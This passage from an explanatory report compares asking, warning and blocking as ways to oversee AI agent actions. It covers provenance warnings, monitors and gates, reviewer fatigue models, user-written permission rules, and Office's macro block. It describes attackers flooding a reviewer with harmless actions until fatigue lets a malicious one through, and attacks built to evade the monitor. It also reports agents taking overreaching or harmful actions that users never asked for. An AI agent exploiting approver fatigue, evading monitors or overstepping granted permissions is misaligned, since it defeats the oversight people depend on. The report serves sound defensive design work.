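
| Notice | Malicious actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on every action | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
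| General provenance warning | 100 | 39,900 | 1 in 400 |
| Specific provenance warning | 80 | 1,998 | 1 in 26 |
| Monitor with 4.2% false alerts | 89 | 4,196 | 1 in 48 |
| Monitor with 0.4% false alerts | 89 | 400 | 1 in 5.5 |

The general warning catches every attack here only because every attack is assumed to involve untrusted data. When it appears, an attack is only 2.5 times as likely as before. The specific warning would appear only when, for example, a recipient or account number came from a stranger's text and not from the user. The rates used here, with the specific warning appearing on 80% of malicious actions and 2% of harmless ones, are invented to illustrate how a warning can miss some attacks and still be far more informative than the general one.

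The last row uses the 0.4% from Anthropic's test of an older classifier, so the 0.4% and the 89% describe different systems. Still, both the false-alert rate and the frequency of attacks make a large difference. If 1 action in 100 were malicious, as it might be for a company under targeted attack, the general warning would be right 1 time in 40, and the monitor with 4.2% false alerts would be right about 1 time in 6.

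People using the Consent Ledger took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, these ratios mean an approver would spend 3.7 hours on general provenance warnings for each real attack, or 27 minutes on alerts from the monitor with 4.2% false alerts.

### What people do when most warnings are wrong

People respond less to warnings after many false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In experiments where people search images for a target, they also miss it more often when it seldom appears. An approver faces both problems, since attacks are rare and most warnings are false.

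Studies of computer dialogs have found similar results. Vance and colleagues summarise two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message repeatedly before its contents changed. In one, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the other, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to a third. A malicious request in a familiar approval prompt also changes the contents of a message the approver is used to seeing.

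Missing rare attacks doesn't require inattention, though. Signal detection theory also gives the threshold that minimises a person's expected losses:

c = ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a missed attack)] ÷ d′

Here d′ measures how well the approver tells malicious actions from harmless ones, and c is the approver's threshold for refusing, so a higher c means a greater readiness to approve. In the Consent Ledger experiment, where half of the proposals were malicious, d′ was about 1.77. Suppose an approver has the same d′ at work, where 1 action in 1,000 is malicious and a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a needless refusal. The best threshold is then c = ln(9.99) ÷ 1.77, or 1.3. At that threshold, the approver refuses only 34% of malicious actions and 1.4% of harmless ones.

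So a rested and sensible approver with one of the best screens tested would allow two thirds of the attacks. If a missed attack were 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, an approver using the best threshold would catch 81% of attacks but also refuse 19% of harmless actions. Few people would keep using an agent if they had to refuse that many. That ratio is also an assumption, but the calculation shows why training approvers to be more suspicious can't solve the problem. They need better evidence about each action, or somebody has to remove most of the harmless actions before they see them.

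### A model of a reviewer who tires

Removing harmless actions from the queue could also reduce the approver's fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) models this in a simulation. The rate of fatigue is assumed, and no human reviewers took part.

In the model, software gives each proposed action a risk score. It allows actions below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer correctly stops a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

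r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. The chance of stopping a dangerous action falls to 60% by request 45 and is 20% from request 65 onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block. An action counts as getting through if the software allowed it or the tired reviewer approved it.

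| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking the reviewer about roughly two thirds of the actions was safer than asking about all of them, because the software's scores, though poor, were better than chance. Skipping low-scoring actions removed more harmless requests than dangerous ones, so the reviewer reached the dangerous ones sooner. Skipping actions at random would not have helped, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five.

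An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by making the agent propose many harmless actions before the malicious one. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, software that requested approval for 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the software requested approval for only 26%, the attack never succeeded until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, but it succeeded about 80% of the time with 250.

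Turan acknowledges that the main result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Several other assumptions are unrealistic. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous. The reviewer never rested and made no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The software could only allow an action or ask about it. If it could also block the most dangerous actions, it could ask the reviewer less often without letting those actions run. The model gives a plausible reason to ask less often, but its figures of 64% and 72% don't show how often a real system should ask.

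### Fewer prompts

Showing fewer prompts addresses both fatigue and false alarms, provided the system drops the right ones, but the benefit may be limited. If Anthropic's figures apply more widely, keeping every session short would raise the share of dangerous commands that people refuse from 5% to about 17%. A prompt that appears twice a week might get more attention than the tenth prompt of a morning, but the tester experiment didn't test prompts that rare.

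Software could learn from a user's past approvals which prompts to drop, but this is risky. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a lasting preference. A system that treated them as permission would keep allowing, without asking, actions that the user had approved carelessly.

Showing fewer provenance warnings means using specific ones instead of showing a general warning whenever an agent has read outside data. But a specific warning about the recipient would miss the problem in the invoice case, as the Verifiable Action Card would.

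### Changing the prompt's appearance

Changing a warning's appearance has the best experimental support. In the app-store experiment, which randomly assigned people to the two designs, changing the appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline over three weeks.

However, the correct response to a forbidden permission in that experiment was always to refuse. If only 1 provenance warning in 400 points to an attack, a design that holds people's attention also makes them spend longer on the 399 false alarms. The analysis covered only apps with a forbidden permission, so it can't show whether the changing design also led students to refuse safe apps. A prompt whose appearance keeps changing may also be easier for a malicious web page to imitate, because users have no fixed design to compare it with.

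A design can instead steer people towards the safe choice. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* describes a test of browser warnings whose graphics promoted the safest option. Many more people followed the advice, but few understood the threat. Steering people works well when the advice is almost always right. On an approval prompt, a large "Deny" button would probably lead people to refuse more actions of all kinds, including ones they wanted.

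### Extra clicks and forced delay

A prompt can also slow approval by adding steps or by disabling the button for a few seconds. Extra steps did little to deter users in Akhawe and Felt's data. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users got past these warnings more often. Of the Firefox users who reached the last of three steps to bypass a warning about a faulty certificate, about 85% completed it. The browsers had different users and designs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of an extra click, but people seem to decide once and then click as many times as necessary.

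None of these studies tested a forced delay. Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning decided faster than those who turned back. Almost half of those who clicked through had decided within 1.5 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for those who turned back. But making the faster group wait two more seconds might only have annoyed them, because they had already made up their minds and the delay would have given them no new information.

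Delays also add up to more than eight minutes if each of 100 prompts takes five seconds longer. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster", and sometimes bypassed permissions altogether. A delay therefore makes most sense on a prompt that is already rare and shows something worth reading, such as a preview of report.csv.

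### Checking the approvers

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too much of an agent's work, and having a second person inspect long unbroken runs of approvals. They tested neither idea. A company could also borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally show its approvers a dangerous-looking command that does nothing. This would measure how many such commands they miss, and it would make requests that look dangerous less rare. However, the approvers might learn to recognise the tests instead of the attacks.

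## How informing and blocking compare in outcomes and costs

The monitor behind the Consent Ledger can describe an action to an approver or block it, and Hossain and colleagues tested both uses. Their results are the closest available to a comparison of informing and blocking on the same kind of evidence, although the two tests used different cases.

### The Ledger's monitor as a gate

When the monitor acts as an execution gate, it blocks any action that it classifies as a violation or as unknown. Hossain and colleagues tested the gate on 24 pairs of tasks that had not been used to develop it, with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, as agents. Each pair consisted of a harmless and a malicious version of a task, and each agent attempted every version five times. From the first critical action onwards, the researchers continued each attempt twice, once with a program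 that approved every action and once with the gate.

| | Llama, no gate | Llama, gate | Qwen, no gate | Qwen, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious runs in which a forbidden action took effect | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

With each agent, the gate prevented about 88% of the forbidden effects and cost four completed tasks.

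The gate's 6 in 120, or 5%, can't be compared directly with the 24.2% of forbidden proposals that people approved using the Ledger, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure how much safer blocking is. Every forbidden proposal in the human experiment reached a person, but the Llama agent proposed a forbidden action in only 58 of its 120 malicious runs, so the gate had nothing to block in more than half of them. The participants also saw only correct statements, while the gate had to rely on whatever the monitor found. The fall from 52 to 6 overstates what a gate would add where people already refuse some requests, because a program approved everything in the runs without a gate.

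A separate test of the monitor, on 120 forbidden and 120 harmless actions, is closer in form to the human experiment. A gate that followed the monitor's verdicts would have let through 7 of the forbidden actions (5.8%) and 113 of the harmless ones (94.2%). People using the Ledger approved 24.2% of forbidden actions and 85.8% of harmless ones. The gate looks better on both counts, but people judged different cases, and the researchers scripted the gate's cases as variants of 24 templates.

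The gate's main weakness is that it depends on a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% for the Llama agent with a full record. Forbidden effects rose only from 6 to 8 in 120. A gate that blocks whatever it can't trace will also block some harmless work when information is missing, and a real company's tools will often leave gaps in the record.

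The gate also depends on the user's own restriction. Without that restriction, forbidden effects rose to 27 in 120 and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120. Attacks designed in advance to evade the monitor doubled the forbidden effects to 12.

Some evidence from real use also favours automatic blocking over manual approval. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

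### Rules that users write in advance

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the researchers supplied the restriction that the gate enforced. In real use, someone has to decide what to forbid, and the user is an obvious candidate. The preregistered study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, run in August 2026, examined how well users make that decision.

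In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel arrangements. One group allowed or refused each of the assistant's 18 actions. A second group had an automated reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, which allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the person. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

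The 11 required actions included booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the seven that overreached included buying a $25 lounge pass. The researcher scripted the overreach and used no injected text or provenance warnings.

| | Asked about every action | Automated reviewer | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
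| Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they stopped 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions was high in all three groups.

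The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. Every action that touched private information was an overreach, so "never" would have stopped all of them without hindering the task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. They then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133.

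Part of the high approval rate may be a selection effect. People who strongly objected to an action could set "never" and avoid the prompt, leaving more permissive people to answer it. But among all participants, including those who set "never", 60% of overreaching actions ran in this group, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed the rules already covered anything serious. The study can't test this because participants weren't asked why they approved.

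Assignment was also only partly random, because more than half of the rule-writing group joined in a later round of recruitment that put everyone into that group. But among the first 94 participants, the gap between this group and people who decided every action was larger, at 25.0 points.

Some overreach is harmless. For example, almost everyone who was asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. People approved 32% of the other overreaching requests when they made every decision themselves, 40% with the automated reviewer and 61% with their own rules.

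The automated reviewer's decisions also allow a rough comparison of asking with blocking on the same actions. It referred all seven overreaching actions to the person, along with three required ones: binning a promotional email, booking the ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Blocking all ten would have stopped every overreach, but only eight of the 11 required actions (73%) would have run. Asking stopped 54% of the overreach, and 97% of the required actions ran.

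Writing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but saved only an estimated 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost, because people had to write the rules first. The saving should grow over months of use, since people write the rules once. "Never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 required ones. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a company that relied on user satisfaction wouldn't notice that one design protected people less.

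The researcher assigned each action to a category beforehand. A real product would need software to do this, which would add errors of its own. The study's own classifier, tested separately, would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped, and blocked 4% of tools outside the forbidden category. Asking the user whenever the classifier had low confidence cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

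### When Office stopped asking about macros

Microsoft Office offers a longer record of what happens when a product moves from warning to blocking. Criminals have long used macros, which are small programs stored inside documents, to install malicious software. Windows tags files that arrive from the internet with the Mark of the Web, which works much like a trust label.

For years, Office opened such a file with a security warning and an "Enable Content" button. According to WeLiveSecurity's *How Emotet is changing tactics* (2022), Word 2000 had a stricter setting that ran only macros signed with a trusted certificate, and Microsoft replaced it with the button in Word 2010 because users complained.

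In 2022, Microsoft removed the button for marked files. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes its replacement, a banner stating that Office has blocked the macros, with a link to an explanation. To run them, the user has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock", or move the file to a folder that Office trusts. The change reached preview users in April 2022. Microsoft withdrew it in July "following user feedback", according to NoLongerSet's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022). Microsoft restored the change on 27 July, and it reached the slowest business release in January 2023.

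Attackers began to abandon macros before the block reached most users. The security company Proofpoint reports in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files (single files that hold others) rose by nearly 175%. Most users didn't have the block until the end of July, so the drop can't have come from macros failing on their computers. Proofpoint attributes the drop to Microsoft's announcements of this change and an earlier one covering older Excel macros.

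The decline lasted. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023) quotes Proofpoint's later finding that macros had "barely made an appearance" that year. IBM separately counted 93% less spam carrying documents with malicious macros than a year earlier. But attackers turned to other methods, and one group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six in a single month. Because these figures count attacks by type and not victims, they don't show that fewer people ended up with infected computers.

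Some of the new methods exploited a gap in the label. A downloaded container file carried the Mark of the Web, but a document inside it did not, so Office showed the old prompt, which was easy to approve. Under the rule for passing on trust labels, the document would have inherited the mark. CyberScoop reports that a Microsoft update in November 2022 fixed part of this problem and that prominent criminal groups then made much less use of ISO files, one of these container formats. A provenance warning would have had the same gap, because the system can't warn about an origin it no longer has a record of.

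Nobody appears to have published figures on how much legitimate work the block disrupted. Microsoft's guidance gives some idea, since it tells businesses to find out which departments depend on macros, ask suppliers to sign theirs, and decide which servers to trust. Even a file on a company's own network could trigger the block if an employee opened it through the server's IP address. The July withdrawal suggests that the disruption was considerable, although complaints come from the people affected and don't measure how many others barely noticed.

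The exceptions create risks too. If a company marks its document-sharing site as trusted, Office runs macros from anyone who can add a file there.

### Certificate errors with no way past

Web browsers made a similar change for some sites. Under HTTP Strict Transport Security, an internet standard published in 2012, a website can tell browsers to accept only secure connections to it. If the site's certificate later fails a check, the browser shows an error with no button to continue. Users can't click through this error as they did with many of the ordinary certificate warnings that Akhawe and Felt recorded.

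The rule can also shut people out over a harmless mistake. If a site's owner forgets to renew a certificate, visitors whose browsers have received the instruction can't get in until the owner fixes it. Such mistakes were common in Akhawe and Felt's data. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker who sets up a different site with a similar name and a valid certificate.

With browsers, the website's owner asks for the strict rule and can prevent false alarms by keeping the certificate valid. Microsoft, by contrast, applied the macro block to everybody, including businesses that relied on macros and had little say. An agent's operator could follow the browser model by letting the finance department decide that raw ledger rows must never leave the company. The finance department knows whether such a transfer is ever legitimate, and would hear about it if the rule interfered with legitimate work.

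### When asking is worth its cost

Whether to ask or block depends on the stakes, the frequency of harm and the quality of the approver's decisions. Suppose a system has to handle many actions of one kind in the same way. Let

- p be the chance that an action is harmful
- L be the loss if a harmful action runs
- B be the benefit if a harmless action runs
- u be the unsafe approval rate and a the legitimate approval rate
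- c be the cost of asking, including the approver's time.

The average value of each policy, per action, is then:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Block | 0 |
| Allow | (1 − p)B − pL |
| Ask | (1 − p)aB − puL − c |

Asking beats blocking when the work it rescues, less the cost of asking, exceeds the harm that approvers let through:

(1 − p)aB − c > puL.

It beats allowing when the harm that approvers stop exceeds the work they wrongly refuse plus the cost of asking:

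p(1 − u)L > (1 − p)(1 − a)B + c.

Asking the approver is therefore best for a middle range of losses, where the harm is large enough to justify the interruption but small enough that a few wrong approvals are tolerable.

Take p = 0.01, B = 1 and c = 0.05, so that one action in 100 is harmful and asking uses up 5% of the value of a harmless action. The range then depends on the approvers:

| Source of the approval rates | u | a | Asking is best when L is between |
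|---|---|---|---|
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 25 and 330 |
| Conventional prompt in the same experiment | 55.0% | 91.7% | 29 and 156 |
| People working with the automated reviewer in the policy study | 46.1% | 88.6% | 30 and 179 |
| Anthropic's testers (u) and Claude Code users (a) | 86.4% | 97.0% | 59 and 105 |

The 88.6% is derived from the share of required actions completed in the policy study. Anthropic's 97% covers all prompts, both harmless and harmful.

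These ranges are illustrative because the rates come from different studies of different actions, and because half of the proposals in the Ledger experiment were malicious, which probably made people more careful than they would be at p = 0.01. If the system could only block or allow an action, it should block once L exceeds 99. A good approval screen mostly matters above that point. Replacing the conventional prompt with the Ledger barely changes the lower end of the range but doubles the upper end, so the system can ask for approval of actions that it would otherwise have to block.

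The two conditions together also show when asking is never worthwhile. A range exists only if

a − u > c ÷ [(1 − p)B].

The difference a − u measures how much more often people approve harmless actions than harmful ones. It is 0.62 for the Ledger and 0.11 for the rates from Anthropic. With the Anthropic rates, if asking costs more than about a tenth of the action's value, it is never the best policy, however large or small the loss from a harmful action.

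Minor actions can reach that point quickly. A decision with the Ledger took a median of 33 seconds, which is the 5% assumed above if the action saves the user 11 minutes. If it saves one minute, c is 0.55, and even the Ledger's range shrinks to losses between about 91 and 124. A detailed provenance screen therefore suits a payment or an email to an outsider far better than a routine file edit.

In the formulas, blocking means stopping every action of one kind. A rule that distinguishes between actions, like the Ledger's gate, has its own values of u and a, and almost no cost of asking. When such a rule has a complete record to work from, the range in which asking a person is best becomes narrower.

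### Blocks that people can override with effort

Office's macro block is a compromise between asking and blocking. It stops the macro by default, but someone with a good reason can still run it after a few deliberate steps. Unlike an ordinary prompt, an override like this should be impossible to perform by reflex, and it should make extra work only for people who want the exception.

The second advantage can be put in the same terms as the decision rule. Let w be the share of harmless actions that people unblock, v the share of harmful ones, and k the effort each time. An overridable block is worth

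(1 − p)w(B − k) − pv(L + k).

Suppose the effort uses up 30% of the action's value, and people unblock half of the harmless actions but only 5% of the harmful ones. With p = 0.01 and B = 1 as before, the compromise beats asking with the Ledger when L is above about 240, and beats an outright block when L is below about 690. These rates are invented, but they show that the compromise suits actions that people sometimes need but that are too dangerous for a simple prompt.

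Much depends on v staying low, which effort alone doesn't ensure. Effort discourages people from unblocking actions they don't much want, whether or not those actions are dangerous, so an attacker can respond by making people want the action more. Cisco Talos' *Emotet coming in hot* describes a November 2022 campaign in which criminals persuaded recipients to move a malicious document to a trusted folder by presenting the step as a security requirement. If such tricks raised v to 24%, asking with the Ledger would be better than the overridable block at every level of loss where either was worth using.

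Still, most attackers dropped macros instead of teaching victims to unblock them, which suggests that the extra steps made the attack less profitable. Attackers continue to get people to carry out the dangerous step themselves, and in 2026 Microsoft still listed this tactic among the techniques that work.

Akhawe and Felt's browser data suggested that extra clicks deter few people once they have decided to continue. The macro override requires more than a click, because the user has to leave the document and know where to look. A better override for agents might require the user to supply a fact. To send report.csv to the auditor, for example, the user might have to change "summary totals only" to "raw invoice rows allowed". Anyone who believed the file held only totals would have no reason to type that, and being asked to would alert them to the problem. This would work only if the system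 knew what was in the file, and nobody seems to have tested it with approvers.

Overrides could also cover actions that a gate can't classify. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing, instead of silently blocking them. In their test with a full record, the monitor returned "unknown" for six of the 120 forbidden actions and two of the 120 harmless ones, so a person would have had few cases to review. If only 1 action in 100 were forbidden, about 33 of every 34 unknown cases would be harmless at those rates, and approvers would soon learn to expect that approving is usually right.

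For actions that the user can undo, the policy study proposes a different compromise, in which the user can cancel during a short countdown or reverse the action afterwards. This places little burden on a user who ignores it. It would suit moving an email to the bin, but would not help once an email has reached the auditor.

Pressure from users can also weaken an overridable block, as it did when Microsoft added the one-click button in Word 2010. A company that introduces a block for its agents should expect requests for an easier override, and can reduce them by making the rule more precise. Blocking only raw ledger rows would produce fewer complaints than blocking every file an agent made after reading a supplier's note, because label creep would make the broader rule block legitimate totals too.
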